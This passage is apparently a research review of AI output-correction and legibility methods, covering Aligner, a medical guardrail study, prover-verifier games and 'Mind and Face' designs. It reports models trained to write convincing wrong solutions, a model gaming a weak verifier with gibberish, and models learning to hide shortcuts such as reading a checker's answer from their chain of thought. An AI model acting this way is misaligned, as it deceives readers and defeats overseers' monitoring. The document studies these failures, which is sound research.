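Missing knowledge alone does not explain these failures. After the change that disabled refusals, Qwen still scored about 82% on multiple-choice questions about illegal activities, but when asked directly whether an action was wrong, it almost always answered no. The change probably caused some of this, as Qwen's score on that direct test fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance. The result is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary versions of these models. Still, it suggests that a model can recognise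 a broken rule in one format and miss it in another, which matters for any system that relies on a model to apply its rules.

Llama 3.1 often identified the problem in its critique, but when it rewrote the reply, it added warnings and left the harmful content in. Those warnings could mislead a reader into thinking the problem had been fixed.

### A separate model that corrects answers

Constitutional AI uses the same model to write and to revise. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trains a second, usually smaller model, a corrector, solely to turn an answer into a preferred one. The writing model doesn't change, so a developer can add the corrector to a commercial model whose parameters are secret, and can update the corrector separately.

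Ji and colleagues built their training set from 27,000 questions, with answers from several open models. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrected answers, human annotators 27%, and a large Llama 2 model 7%. Answers that already met the principles stayed unchanged. Training then minimises this quantity:

Loss = − average of log μ(c | a, x)

Here x is the question, a is the original answer and c is the corrected one. μ(c | a, x) is the probability the corrector assigns to c, given the question and the original answer. The loss falls as that probability rises. A token of the correction adds 0.69 to the loss if its probability is 0.5, and 0.11 if its probability is 0.9. Ordinary fine-tuning uses the same formula without a. Ji and colleagues argue that improving an existing answer is easier than writing one from nothing, which is why a small corrector can help a much larger model.

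The formula rewards only a match with the sample correction. It has no term for preserving the original, so the corrector will stay close to the original only as far as its examples did. To keep the examples close, GPT-4 was instructed to make as few changes as possible, add no outside information, and leave answers that were already harmless unchanged.

To teach the corrector when to leave text alone, Ji and colleagues first trained it on examples where the "correction" was identical to the original, then added real corrections. They later found a pattern of activity in the trained corrector associated with correcting as opposed to copying. Strengthening or weakening this pattern changed how heavily the corrector edited, roughly linearly. A developer could in principle adjust the pattern to control how much of the original is kept.

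They tested the corrector on 11 writing models, with GPT-4 and human annotators choosing between the original and corrected answers. The results are net win rates:

Net win rate = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + draws)

With the 7-billion-parameter corrector, the average was 23.8% for harmlessness. For helpfulness, Ji and colleagues report 68.9% on tests of empathy and of reasoning about dialogues, and 21.9% on two sets of safety-related questions. If there were no draws, 21.9% would mean that judges preferred the corrected answer about 61 times in 100.

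Ji and colleagues also compared the corrector with two methods that ask the writing model to revise its own answer. One used prompts from Constitutional AI, without the training that normally follows. Each table cell gives the net win rates, in percent, for helpfulness and then harmlessness.

| Writing model | Constitutional AI prompts | Self-critique | Aligner (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.0 / 9.7 | 26.6 / 15.3 | 17.5 / 26.9 |
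| Alpaca2-7B | 20.0 / 24.1 | 30.1 / 14.4 | 36.6 / 58.9 |
| Beaver-7B | 5.0 / 7.7 | 12.8 / −11.6 | 15.4 / 9.0 |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | −0.5 / 27.4 | 15.0 / 11.1 | 17.8 / 19.5 |

Aligner did best on both measures for two of the four models. Self-criticism made GPT-4 more helpful than Aligner did, and the Constitutional AI prompts made Llama 2 more harmless. The stronger case for a separate corrector may be that it takes fewer resources to train. For a 70-billion-parameter writer, Ji and colleagues estimate that DPO would need about 11 times the training resources of a 7-billion-parameter corrector, and reinforcement learning from human feedback about 22 times. But every answer takes longer, because a second model has to run.

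### What the corrector changes

For these measures, judges chose the more helpful or less harmful answer. Nobody asked them whether the corrected answer still made the same points or told the user that something had been removed. In the examples Ji and colleagues print, it often did neither.

In one example, a user asks for a clever way to insult someone's intelligence without offensive language. GPT-4 suggests "You certainly have an interesting perspective" and adds that it is better to be kind. The corrector deletes the suggestion and keeps the advice about kindness. The user can see that the question wasn't answered, but can't tell that GPT-4 had answered it.

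The corrector can also replace advice that breaks no obvious rule. In one example, a parent writes that their daughter has been watching YouTube against instructions, and the writing model recommends taking away her tablet. The corrected answer is to have an honest conversation "instead of taking away her tablet privileges". This may be better advice, but it contradicts the original, which the parent never sees.

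In a third example, a user is proud of building a shelf from odd parts. The writing model congratulates the user and offers to help with any concerns about "stability or durability". The corrector removes the mention of stability and writes, "I'm sure your shelf will be sturdy and functional". The rewrite loses a useful hint and expresses certainty about the shelf's sturdiness, though neither model had evidence for it.

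Ji and colleagues measured the corrector's honesty with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The 7-billion-parameter corrector improved answers by 4.0% on average but made GPT-4's 1.2% worse. They conclude that it adds no extra false information, but a test about misconceptions would not detect unfounded reassurance about a shelf.

Some of the changes make the system more open. GPT-4 often refused with a single line, such as "Sorry, but I can't assist with that," and the corrector tends to add a reason and some alternatives. On average, it more than tripled the length of Claude 2's very short answers and shortened the largest Llama 2 model's answers by about a quarter, so it seems to do far more than delete forbidden phrases.

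The corrector is also harder to inspect than the argument for written rules implies. Its principles went into the training examples, and the finished model does not record which one it applied. Changing a rule means retraining the corrector, though this takes less compute than retraining the writer. Ji and colleagues found that the corrector can follow extra instructions in its prompt, such as prioritizing empathy, so small adjustments may not need any training.

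### Correcting one sentence at a time

A corrector that runs only after the answer is finished cannot affect how the model writes it. *Stream Aligner*, by Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), corrects the answer one sentence at a time. The writing model produces a sentence, the corrector copies or rewrites it, and the writing model continues from the corrected text. The loss has the same form as before, but the corrector now reads the question, the corrected text so far and the new sentence, and learns to produce a better version of that sentence.

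Editors like RARR can correct a fact but leave in place a later conclusion that depended on the error. The new design addresses this by having later sentences build on the corrected one. However, it never goes back to earlier sentences, so it can't repair a contradiction that only becomes apparent later.

Lou and colleagues report that a corrector with 2 billion parameters improved a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by up to 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness. An 8-billion-parameter corrector raised the mathematics score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by 3.5%. Harmlessness kept rising as the corrector changed more sentences, but helpfulness eventually began to fall because the answers became too long. Bai and colleagues had seen a similar trade-off over repeated revisions.

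Removals are even harder to trace here. If the corrector removes a warning from the second sentence, the writing model continues from the text without it. No complete uncorrected answer exists, so an auditor who wanted one would have to run the writing model again without the corrector.

### A medical interview with a rewriting filter

The case for withholding information is clearer in medicine, because the law in many countries reserves diagnosis for licensed professionals. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a system that interviews patients by text and leaves every individual decision to a physician. g-AMIE adds a guardrail to AMIE, Google's research system for medical conversations.

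The rule forbids "individualized medical advice". This covers any diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms or results, and any recommendation of a treatment, test, referral or lifestyle change for that patient. Separate parts of the system, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, do the work:

1. A dialogue agent asks about the patient's symptoms and history. Once it has a list of possible diagnoses, it asks further questions to tell them apart, without revealing the list. It then summarises what the patient has told it and invites corrections.
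2. A guardrail agent checks each message before the patient sees it. If the message contains individual advice, the guardrail rewrites it, with up to three attempts.
3. After the interview, a third agent writes a clinical note with the likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A physician reads the transcript, the note and the draft, and can edit the note and the message. The physician then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

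The dialogue agent is already instructed to avoid advice, but Vedadi and colleagues added the guardrail because worried patients press for answers, and a model trained to be helpful may give advice anyway. The rule is written in the guardrail's prompt as a definition with examples, so a developer can read and change it without training any model. Of the systems discussed here, this one most closely follows the original argument for separate rules.

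Applying the rule is harder than writing it. To test the guardrail, three medical students labelled 1,309 messages from 100 earlier conversations and agreed 80% of the time. The researchers based the final labels on the two students who agreed most, and the guardrail matched those labels on 96% of messages. The conversations averaged 13 messages, so a 4% error rate would mean roughly one mistake for every two conversations. Some mistakes would be needless rewrites, and others would be advice that the guardrail missed.

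The filter also checks for advice in what a message states, but questions can imply things without stating them. The dialogue agent chooses its later questions to distinguish between possible diagnoses, so an attentive patient might guess which ones it is considering.

### How the study worked

Vedadi and colleagues wrote 60 scenarios, each with a known diagnosis, for actors to play in text chats. Each actor played the same scenario three times: with g-AMIE, with a primary care physician early in their career, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Each human group had 20 members and followed the same rule against giving individual advice. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, oversaw the cases without knowing who had done the interview. Independent physicians then rated the results.

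| Measure | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that kept to the rule | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Interviews that definitely broke it | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| Top diagnosis was correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Raters favourable about overall quality after oversight | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

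An AI judge scored the diagnoses against the known answers. g-AMIE also asked about 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each scenario, more than either human group did. It still seems to have reached good conclusions while withholding them from patients.

Vedadi and colleagues say that the study's comparison with people probably underestimates what clinicians can do. Physicians learn to connect their questions to a diagnosis as they go, and nobody had trained them to interview in this restricted way. Only one rater judged each interview for compliance, and some cases were borderline. In one, g-AMIE told a patient that it would help to keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. The study also did not test g-AMIE with the guardrail switched off, so it cannot show how much of the compliance came from rewriting and how much from the dialogue agent's own instructions.

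Patients in this system know that some content is being withheld. The researchers told the actors not to expect a diagnosis during the chat. When one actor asked whether the symptoms could mean cancer, g-AMIE replied that it could not give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities at that stage. The physician sees the likely diagnoses, and the patient receives them later in the approved message, whereas content that Aligner deletes is lost. The patient still cannot see individual rewrites, and Vedadi and colleagues describe no view that would show the physician what the guardrail had changed.

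The rule could also delay urgent care because, read literally, it covers telling a patient to go to hospital, which is a recommendation for the individual. Overseeing physicians later asked for more ways to act on urgent cases, such as phoning the patient directly or calling an ambulance.

### What the physician adds

The physician is there to take responsibility for the decision, but the physicians' edits did not reliably improve g-AMIE's cases. Independent raters found that the diagnoses did not improve in 93.3% of scenarios, including 21.7% of all scenarios in which they got worse. The raters also judged that the physicians had failed to edit the message to the patient appropriately in 43.3% of cases. Reviewing a g-AMIE case did take about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

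Some of this may reflect disagreement among doctors, since the raters and overseers could have had different settings in mind. The overseers also had no training in the task and found it mentally demanding. They were better at correcting invented or misremembered details, which appeared about as often in g-AMIE's notes as in those from the human groups. In one case g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, and so rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. That kind of error starts in the interview record, and a filter that checks only for forbidden advice would miss it.

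### Tentative answers in place of silence

Google has since tried a less restrictive approach with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues gave a newer version of AMIE to 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. The patients chatted with it up to five days before seeing a clinician. At the end of the chat, AMIE gave them possible diagnoses to raise at the appointment, with clear disclaimers, and suggested next steps if they asked.

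This approach relies mostly on wording. The newer system includes the diagnoses that g-AMIE leaves out, so it has to convey how uncertain they are. That caution was justified, because a patient who took the first suggestion as settled could easily have been wrong. According to medical records eight weeks later, the final diagnosis was among AMIE's suggestions in 90% of cases and among its first three in 75%.

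A physician watched every chat by screen sharing and could stop it if the patient seemed in danger or distress. None of the 100 chats met the criteria for stopping. The same physician then spoke with the patient and corrected any errors, so patients did not have to rely on AMIE's wording alone. This arrangement requires a doctor to be present throughout, which g-AMIE avoids by having the physician review the case later.

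The clinic had already excluded emergencies, and the study excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies. Patients reported high satisfaction and viewed AI more positively afterwards. The surveys covered the quality of the conversation and attitudes to AI, so they don't show whether patients' understanding of "possible" matched AMIE's accuracy. Every patient received the tentative diagnoses, so the study cannot show whether patients were better informed than they would have been after an interview without them.

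## The case for solving first and explaining afterwards

An AI system can be free to give a correct answer, and the reader may still have no way to tell that it is correct. In an extreme example from November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. He had produced it with the company's model Claude, and it was in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two mathematics organisations confirmed the proof the next day. But it runs to millions of lines of code, Alpöge published no paper explaining it, and mathematicians are still trying to understand how it works.

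Most people who ask a chatbot a question have no proof checker, so they have to judge the answer by the explanation that comes with it. People who favour separation suggest having one model solve the problem in whatever way works best (the content stage) and a second rewrite the solution so that a reader can check it (the wording stage). The main evidence for this design is that a model trained to do both jobs at once got fewer answers right.

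### Correct solutions that people struggle to follow

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, call a solution legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any errors. They took a model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family that had been trained on some human-written mathematics and used reinforcement learning to train it further on school mathematics problems, rewarding only a correct final answer. Accuracy rose, but the solutions grew longer as the model began solving each question in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

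Contractors then had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They were slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions than with those of the model it started from. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary for general readers, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors. Someone with an hour and a pencil might have made sense of many of these solutions, but users rarely spend that long on a chatbot's answer.

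### The prover-verifier game

To keep solutions legible, Kirchner and colleagues trained a large prover model against a much smaller verifier model. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier reads a problem and a proposed solution, then estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. The prover's prompt tells it to be either helpful or sneaky. In both roles, it earns reward for solutions that the verifier rates as likely to be correct, but the helpful prover's solutions must be correct and the sneaky prover's must be incorrect.

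The ideal outcome has two properties:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts all of its solutions.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

No real pair of models achieves either property perfectly, so the researchers looked for progress towards them. In each round, they trained a verifier on solutions from earlier provers, including the sneaky ones, then trained the prover against that verifier. A trick that worked in one round became training data for the next verifier, so the sneaky prover had to find another.

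Its early solutions were full of obvious mistakes, but later ones often had a single small flaw. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet. Paint costs $50 a gallon, and each gallon covers 400 square feet. The sneaky solution sets out every step properly but gives 1,150 / 400 as 3.25, so the flatmates would need four gallons and pay $100 each. The correct figure is 2.875, so they need three gallons and should pay $75 each.

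A verifier trained without such an opponent can be fooled. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small verifier that did well on a fixed set of solutions. But when its scores served as the reward for training another model, that model learned after about 450 steps to fool the verifier with a single character such as "{" or with long runs of gibberish.

In the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, the verifiers became harder to fool over successive rounds, including for sneaky provers that the researchers trained separately as a test. The game worked when the verifier's pre-training had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much computing power as the prover's, but training became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust, and the prover's solutions were hard to read.

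The main test of legibility used 75 contractors and about 16,000 judgements. By the end of training, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as those of the starting model, although the prover solved many more problems. Text that a small model could check was therefore also easier for people to check, even though nobody had trained for that directly. Sneaky solutions also seemed to become harder for people to catch, but that finding comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue could have affected it.

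### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was still less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, at about 60% compared with about 80%, according to Kim and Lee. OpenAI reports that the legible model kept half the gain in accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

They also suspected they had overestimated it. Their prover's only reasoning was the solution it showed the reader, so it had to work out the answer and explain it in the same text. They suggested training one model to reason freely for accuracy and a second to turn that reasoning into a readable proof. This would also avoid rewarding the first model for how its reasoning looks, which they feared might teach it to hide its intentions.

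### The decoupled game

Kim and Lee built a version of this design. They train a solver for accuracy and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's solution and writes a new explanation. In its faithful role, it has to keep the solver's final answer and convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it also sees the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one.

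Kim and Lee changed the definition of completeness so that a system can count as checkable even if its solver sometimes fails. Their verifier must accept the translation whenever its answer is correct, but the answer doesn't have to be correct every time.

Write t for the faithful translation and t′ for the sneaky one. The verifier's score for a text is v, from 0 to 1. The function correct() is 1 if the text's final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and same() is 1 if the final answer matches the solver's. The two utilities are:

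Verifier's utility = −½ × average of [ loss(v(t), correct(t)) + loss(v(t′), correct(t′)) ]

Translator's utility = ½ × average of [ r(v(t), same(t)) + r(v(t′), 1 − correct(t′)) ]

The loss is zero when the score matches the truth and grows as the difference between them increases. With cross-entropy, a standard choice, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.1 if the solution is right and 2.3 if it is wrong. The function r is the translator's reward. It must reward any text that fits its role more highly than any text that doesn't, whatever the verifier's score. Among texts that fit, it must give higher rewards for higher scores.

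Kim and Lee analyse a game in which the verifier first commits to a scoring method, taking into account that the translator will respond in whatever way benefits it most. An equilibrium is a state in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy. They prove that at every equilibrium, the faithful translation has the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound. Conversely, a verifier and translator with these properties can always form an equilibrium.

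The proof starts from the fact that a perfect judge of correctness would have a utility of zero, the highest possible. The verifier moves first and could choose to be that judge, so at equilibrium it must make no errors on the texts it receives. Kim and Lee then rule out each way the result could fail:

- If the verifier gave a correct translation less than full marks, its utility would be below zero.
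- If some wrong solution could score above zero, the sneaky translator would earn more by switching to it.
- If the faithful translation changed the solver's answer, restoring that answer would earn more, because r puts role-fitting texts first.

When the solver is wrong, the translator still passes on the wrong answer and the verifier rejects it. This is good for honesty because the error stays visible.

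But "correct" here refers only to the final answer. A verifier that ignored the explanation and solved every problem itself would satisfy the theorem, and so would a translator that wrote nonsense followed by the solver's answer. The hope is that a weak verifier, which can't solve the problems alone, will have to rely on the explanation, but the theorem doesn't establish that training will turn out this way.

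### What the training reward encourages

The reward that Kim and Lee used in training differs from the one in the theorem. For each solver solution, the translator writes four versions. Software converts the verifier's scores to a common scale on which the group averages zero and has a standard deviation of one. In the faithful role, the rewards are:

- −2 if the translation changes the solver's answer
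- −2 if it keeps the answer but its score is at or below the group average
- its normalised score if it keeps the answer, scores above average, and the solver is right
- minus its normalised score if it keeps the answer, scores above average, and the solver is wrong.

Suppose that three of the four versions score 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3, and that all four keep the solver's answer.

| Normalised score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
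|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| −0.3 | −2 | −2 |

The translator gets the highest reward for the most convincing version of the solution when the solver is correct, but for a version only slightly more convincing than average when the solver is wrong. This discourages the translator from presenting a mistake as persuasively as it can.

However, the rule penalises a version that makes the mistake easy to see even more. If the verifier detects the error and gives a below-average score, the reward is −2, the same as for changing the answer. In a group of four, no normalised score can exceed about 1.7, so the most persuasive version of a wrong answer always gets a reward above −2.

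The training method also compares each reward with the average of the other three. The scores must average zero, so the fourth version scores −1.4 and gets a reward of −2. The version that scored 1.2 gets a reward of −1.2, which is above the others' average of −1.5, so training makes this persuasive version of a wrong answer slightly more likely.

The translator's prompt in the faithful role doesn't include the correct answer either. To behave differently when the solver is wrong, the translator would have to detect the error itself.

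### The experiment

Kim and Lee used Llama-2-7b-chat, a model from 2023, as both solver and translator, and the smaller Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. They trained the verifier on 8,000 school mathematics problems and the solver and translator on another 8,000, over eight rounds. They then measured accuracy on 1,024 new problems.

| System | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 before training | 9.6% |
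| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translation kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases, so about two answers in 1,024 changed. The sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had improved.

The comparison with the ordinary game is weaker than it looks. Kim and Lee ran their own version of the game with different models and a different training method, and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer to speed things up. They stopped after the fourth round because the sneaky prover could no longer catch up. The gap between 22.3% and 57.0% is also much wider than the one Kirchner and colleagues found, so some of it may come from these choices and from the weaker starting model.

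The 99.8% agreement shows little about the explanations. The translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, so a model could reach that figure by copying that answer.

### Explanations with missing or invented steps

Kim and Lee print a sample that shows the problem. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find the total. The solver calculates 3 × 42 = 126, adds 42 and answers 168. The first translation, from before training, includes all these steps. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translation includes the steps that give 42 and 126 but leaves out the addition before giving the answer as 168.

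The sneaky translation from the same round has the same two steps and gives 126 as the answer. A quick reader may think it is the better explanation because its answer follows from the line before. Kim and Lee present the later faithful translation as an improvement because it is shorter and more direct. This is only one example, but it shows that a translation can keep the right answer and lose the step that justifies it.

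A translator could also supply reasoning that the solver never used. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, tested something similar with seven models that translate written proofs into Lean. They altered a value, a symbol or a step in each proof and checked whether the translation contained the change. A faithful translation would have kept it, even if it was wrong, but most of the translations didn't. A false step will usually fail to compile in Lean, so this task gives a model more reason to repair a proof than writing for people would.

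Whether invented reasoning matters depends on what the reader needs. Kirchner and colleagues distinguish legibility from explainability, which concerns how the model reached its answer. A proof is valid no matter how anyone found it, so a mathematician loses little if the translator comes up with a better argument. But a patient who asks why a system recommends a drug needs the solver's real reason. If the solver relied on a misread test result and the translator writes a sensible-sounding reason instead, the patient's doctor loses the chance to catch the mistake.

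### Readers as checkers

Kim and Lee did not ask people to judge their translations, so the evidence that this kind of training helps human readers still comes from the earlier experiment. One reason for concern is a fact-checking study that Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) cite in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In that study, explanations from a language model made people faster but also led them to accept wrong answers that sounded convincing.

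Zhang and colleagues propose that the reader question the model and accept a claim only after it passes a series of small checks. Someone reviewing a conference timetable, for example, could pick one requirement at random and compare it with the room bookings. If the timetable breaks one of 20 requirements, each random check has a 1 in 20 chance of finding it. More checks catch more false claims, but each one is also another chance for the reader to reject a true claim by mistake. If each round goes right 98% of the time, a true claim is guaranteed only about an 82% chance of passing ten rounds. Zhang and colleagues have tested this only with models in the reader's place.

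A checker of this kind needs something definite to check. The translator also has to be trained on problems with known answers, because its reward depends on them. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that legible writing would carry over to subjects without known answers, but they trained on one set of problems and did not test this.

### Thinking first with a single model

Kim and Lee acknowledge another possible reason for the ordinary game's poor result. Its prover wrote the proof without any private reasoning beforehand. If that caused the loss, a single model that thinks before it explains might do as well as a separate solver and translator.

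Nobody has settled this for the prover-verifier game, but research on output formats offers a close comparison. Developers often ask a model to answer in a rigid format such as JSON, which other software can read. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, found that such formats made six open-weight models less accurate at mathematics, science and logic puzzles. They tried two remedies. In one, the model answered freely and then reformatted its answer in a second pass. In the other, it reasoned privately and then wrote the formatted answer directly.

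The second pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in 2. Private reasoning improved accuracy in 43 and reduced it in 11, but its average gain was larger (9.2 points, against 6.8). On these tasks, then, much of the benefit came from working out the answer before presenting it, which a single model could do.

In writing tasks, by contrast, private reasoning didn't protect quality, but leaving the formatting to a second pass mostly did. When Lee and colleagues asked GPT-5 nano for documents in LaTeX, a typesetting language, its quality score fell by 4.8 points without private reasoning and by 7.9 points with it. When the model wrote the text first and formatted it afterwards, the score fell by only 1.5 and 1.1 points, respectively.

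The loss in accuracy may also shrink as models improve. Three newer commercial models in the same study, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format. But when Fan (2026) gave Haiku 4.5 harder problems and a more demanding format in *Capacity, Not Format*, its accuracy fell from 89% to 54%. Much of this loss occurred because the model ran out of room before finishing its answer. Its accuracy recovered to 82% when it reasoned first and formatted afterwards. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, still dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

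Fan concludes that formatting reduces accuracy when a problem is close to the limit of what the model can do. If explaining has the same effect, doing it in a separate step would help most on the hardest problems, where readers are also least able to check the answer.

### Explaining a proof that software has checked

The translator is less likely to make mistakes when the solver's output is already complete and exact. A Lean proof states every assumption and names every fact it uses, so *AIProver* (2026) treats translating such proofs into ordinary language as much more reliable than the reverse. It reports that the usual errors are omissions and small changes in meaning, which a second model can catch by comparing the two versions. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to write the prose and a different model to check it, so that the two wouldn't overlook the same errors.

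*Symbolic Informalization* (2026) proposes removing the language model from the wording stage. A language model finds the proof, a proof system checks it, and a program with fixed rules puts it into words. This returns to the design of the 1990s text generators, which were known for stiff prose. The researchers hope to overcome that problem with better rules.

Such a program could in principle turn every line of the Riemann proof into English, but the result would be too long for anyone to read. A useful explanation has to leave out nearly everything except the few ideas that make the proof work. Lean can confirm that each step is valid, but it can't identify which steps a reader needs.

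## The case for keeping candid reasoning and reports apart from the graded answer

The designs described so far are meant to improve the text that users read. Some researchers instead want the system to leave an honest record outside the answer, because they expect training to make answers smooth and agreeable but sometimes less honest. That record could be the model's chain of thought or a report it writes after answering. It would be mainly for the developer and any software that monitors for misconduct, so a user could still receive a misleading answer.

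When judges score an answer, a model can gain by hiding a shortcut or a doubt. It has no such incentive in a separate text that nobody scores, or that a judge scores only for honesty. Developers can then polish the answer's wording as much as they like, as long as the pressure to polish doesn't affect the separate text. Experiments suggest that it affects that text quite easily.

### Mind and Face

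Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed using two models, which he called the Shoggoth and the Face. A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and an internet joke depicts language models as shoggoths wearing smiling masks. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* renamed the pair "mind" and "face" to avoid loaded terms, and Kokotajlo agrees that the new names are clearer.

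The Mind works through the problem in a chain of thought and reaches a conclusion. The Face reads both and writes the reply. Only the Face is trained to please the judges, so the Mind isn't rewarded for reasoning that sounds pleasant.

Suppose a user asks about a business plan. The Mind reasons that the business will run out of money within a year, and the Face writes that the plan is "ambitious, with some areas to refine". This misleads the user, but a developer can see how by comparing the two texts. With a single model, the same training might also have removed the forecast from the reasoning, leaving no discrepancy for the developer to find.

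Keeping one model and never scoring its chain of thought would be simpler, but it may not be enough to keep the reasoning candid. In November 2025, Jacob Drori, Luke Marks and colleagues trained models with penalties that applied only to the answer, and found that the reasoning became less candid too. They call this effect feedback spillover.

### How a penalty on the answer reaches the reasoning

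*Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes two kinds of spillover, parametric and conditional. Parametric spillover occurs because the same parameters produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking text everywhere. Conditional spillover occurs because the model bases its answer partly on the reasoning that precedes it. Safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking answers, so training reinforces that reasoning.

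Both causes are visible in the formula for a policy gradient, the standard way of adjusting a model in reinforcement learning. The model writes some reasoning and an answer, and software computes a reward r from the answer alone. In the simplest version of the method, the change to the model's parameters is proportional to:

Update = r × (g_reasoning + g_answer)

Here g_reasoning is the direction of change that would make this piece of reasoning more likely, and g_answer is the direction that would make this answer more likely, given the reasoning. A high reward therefore reinforces both texts, even though nobody scored the reasoning. If the reward is the sum of a task score and a penalty, the update has four parts:

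Update = task × g_reasoning + task × g_answer + penalty × g_reasoning + penalty × g_answer

Penalising an answer can also change the reasoning that led to it. This conditional spillover comes from the term penalty × g_reasoning, where g_reasoning is the gradient for the reasoning tokens. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and the model loses 1 point if the answer mentions a shortcut it used. Suppose also that the answer mentions the shortcut 80% of the time after candid reasoning, and 10% of the time after evasive reasoning that leaves it out. If all the answers are correct, candid reasoning earns 0.2 points on average and evasive reasoning earns 0.9, so training will favour evasive reasoning.

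The remedy, which Drori and colleagues call reward targeting, is to delete that part of the update. The reasoning then earns credit only for the task, so both kinds of reasoning in the example earn 1.

Parametric spillover comes from penalty × g_answer. This part has to stay, since it is what teaches the model to write the desired kind of answer, but it also changes parameters that produce the reasoning. Using separate models solves this problem. With both remedies in place, the updates are:

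Mind's update = task × g_reasoning

Face's update = (task + penalty) × g_answer

Kokotajlo's condition that only the Face should learn to please requires both separate models and reward targeting. With separate models alone, the Mind would still get more reward for reasoning that led the Face to write a clean answer.

Reward targeting also requires the developer to tell the parts of the reward apart. That is easy when a program marks the answer and a separate rule sets the penalty. But ordinary preference training gives the whole answer a single score, and it isn't obvious how to divide that score.

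### Three experiments with small models

Drori and colleagues tested the remedies on three tasks, using models from Alibaba's Qwen family with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They penalised answers that contained something unwanted, then ran the same check on the chain of thought without using the result in training. The detection rate is the share of chains of thought in which the check found the unwanted item. They designed the tasks to require the unwanted behaviour. If the model kept succeeding while the detection rate fell, it was presumably doing the same thing without writing it down.

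In one task, the model had to solve a puzzle and submit its solution by running a small program that checked it. The researchers had randomised the expected answer, so the model could reliably succeed only by opening the program and reading the answer. In one version, they penalised the word "verifier", the prompt's name for the program. In another, a language model judged whether the answer mentioned reading the program's code.

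Another task was to factor the derivative of a polynomial. The penalty applied if the answer contained the fully expanded derivative. For example, the derivative of (x − 1)²(x + 2), a simpler polynomial than those in the test, is 3x² − 3 when expanded and 3(x − 1)(x + 1) when factored. The product rule gives the factored derivative without the expanded form, and the prompt included examples of this.

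In the remaining task, the model answered questions that came with a hint, such as "My professor told me the correct answer is…". The correct answers were random, so the model had to use the hint. A language model judged whether the text mentioned the hint.

The table gives approximate averages over ten runs. The reward combines the task score with the penalty, so it is best compared within a row.

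| Task | Penalty alone: reward, detection rate | Penalty with both remedies: reward, detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Checking program, penalised word | 1.0, 0% | 1.0, 85% |
| Checking program, judged penalty | 0.45, 6% | 0.53, 21% |
| Polynomials | high, near 0% | 1.0, 26% |
| Questions with hints | high, low | near 0, similar to training without a penalty |

The result for the word "verifier" is the most dramatic but is the weakest evidence, because a model can stop using a word without hiding anything. In an earlier experiment, the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth", and the model often wrote "answer" instead.

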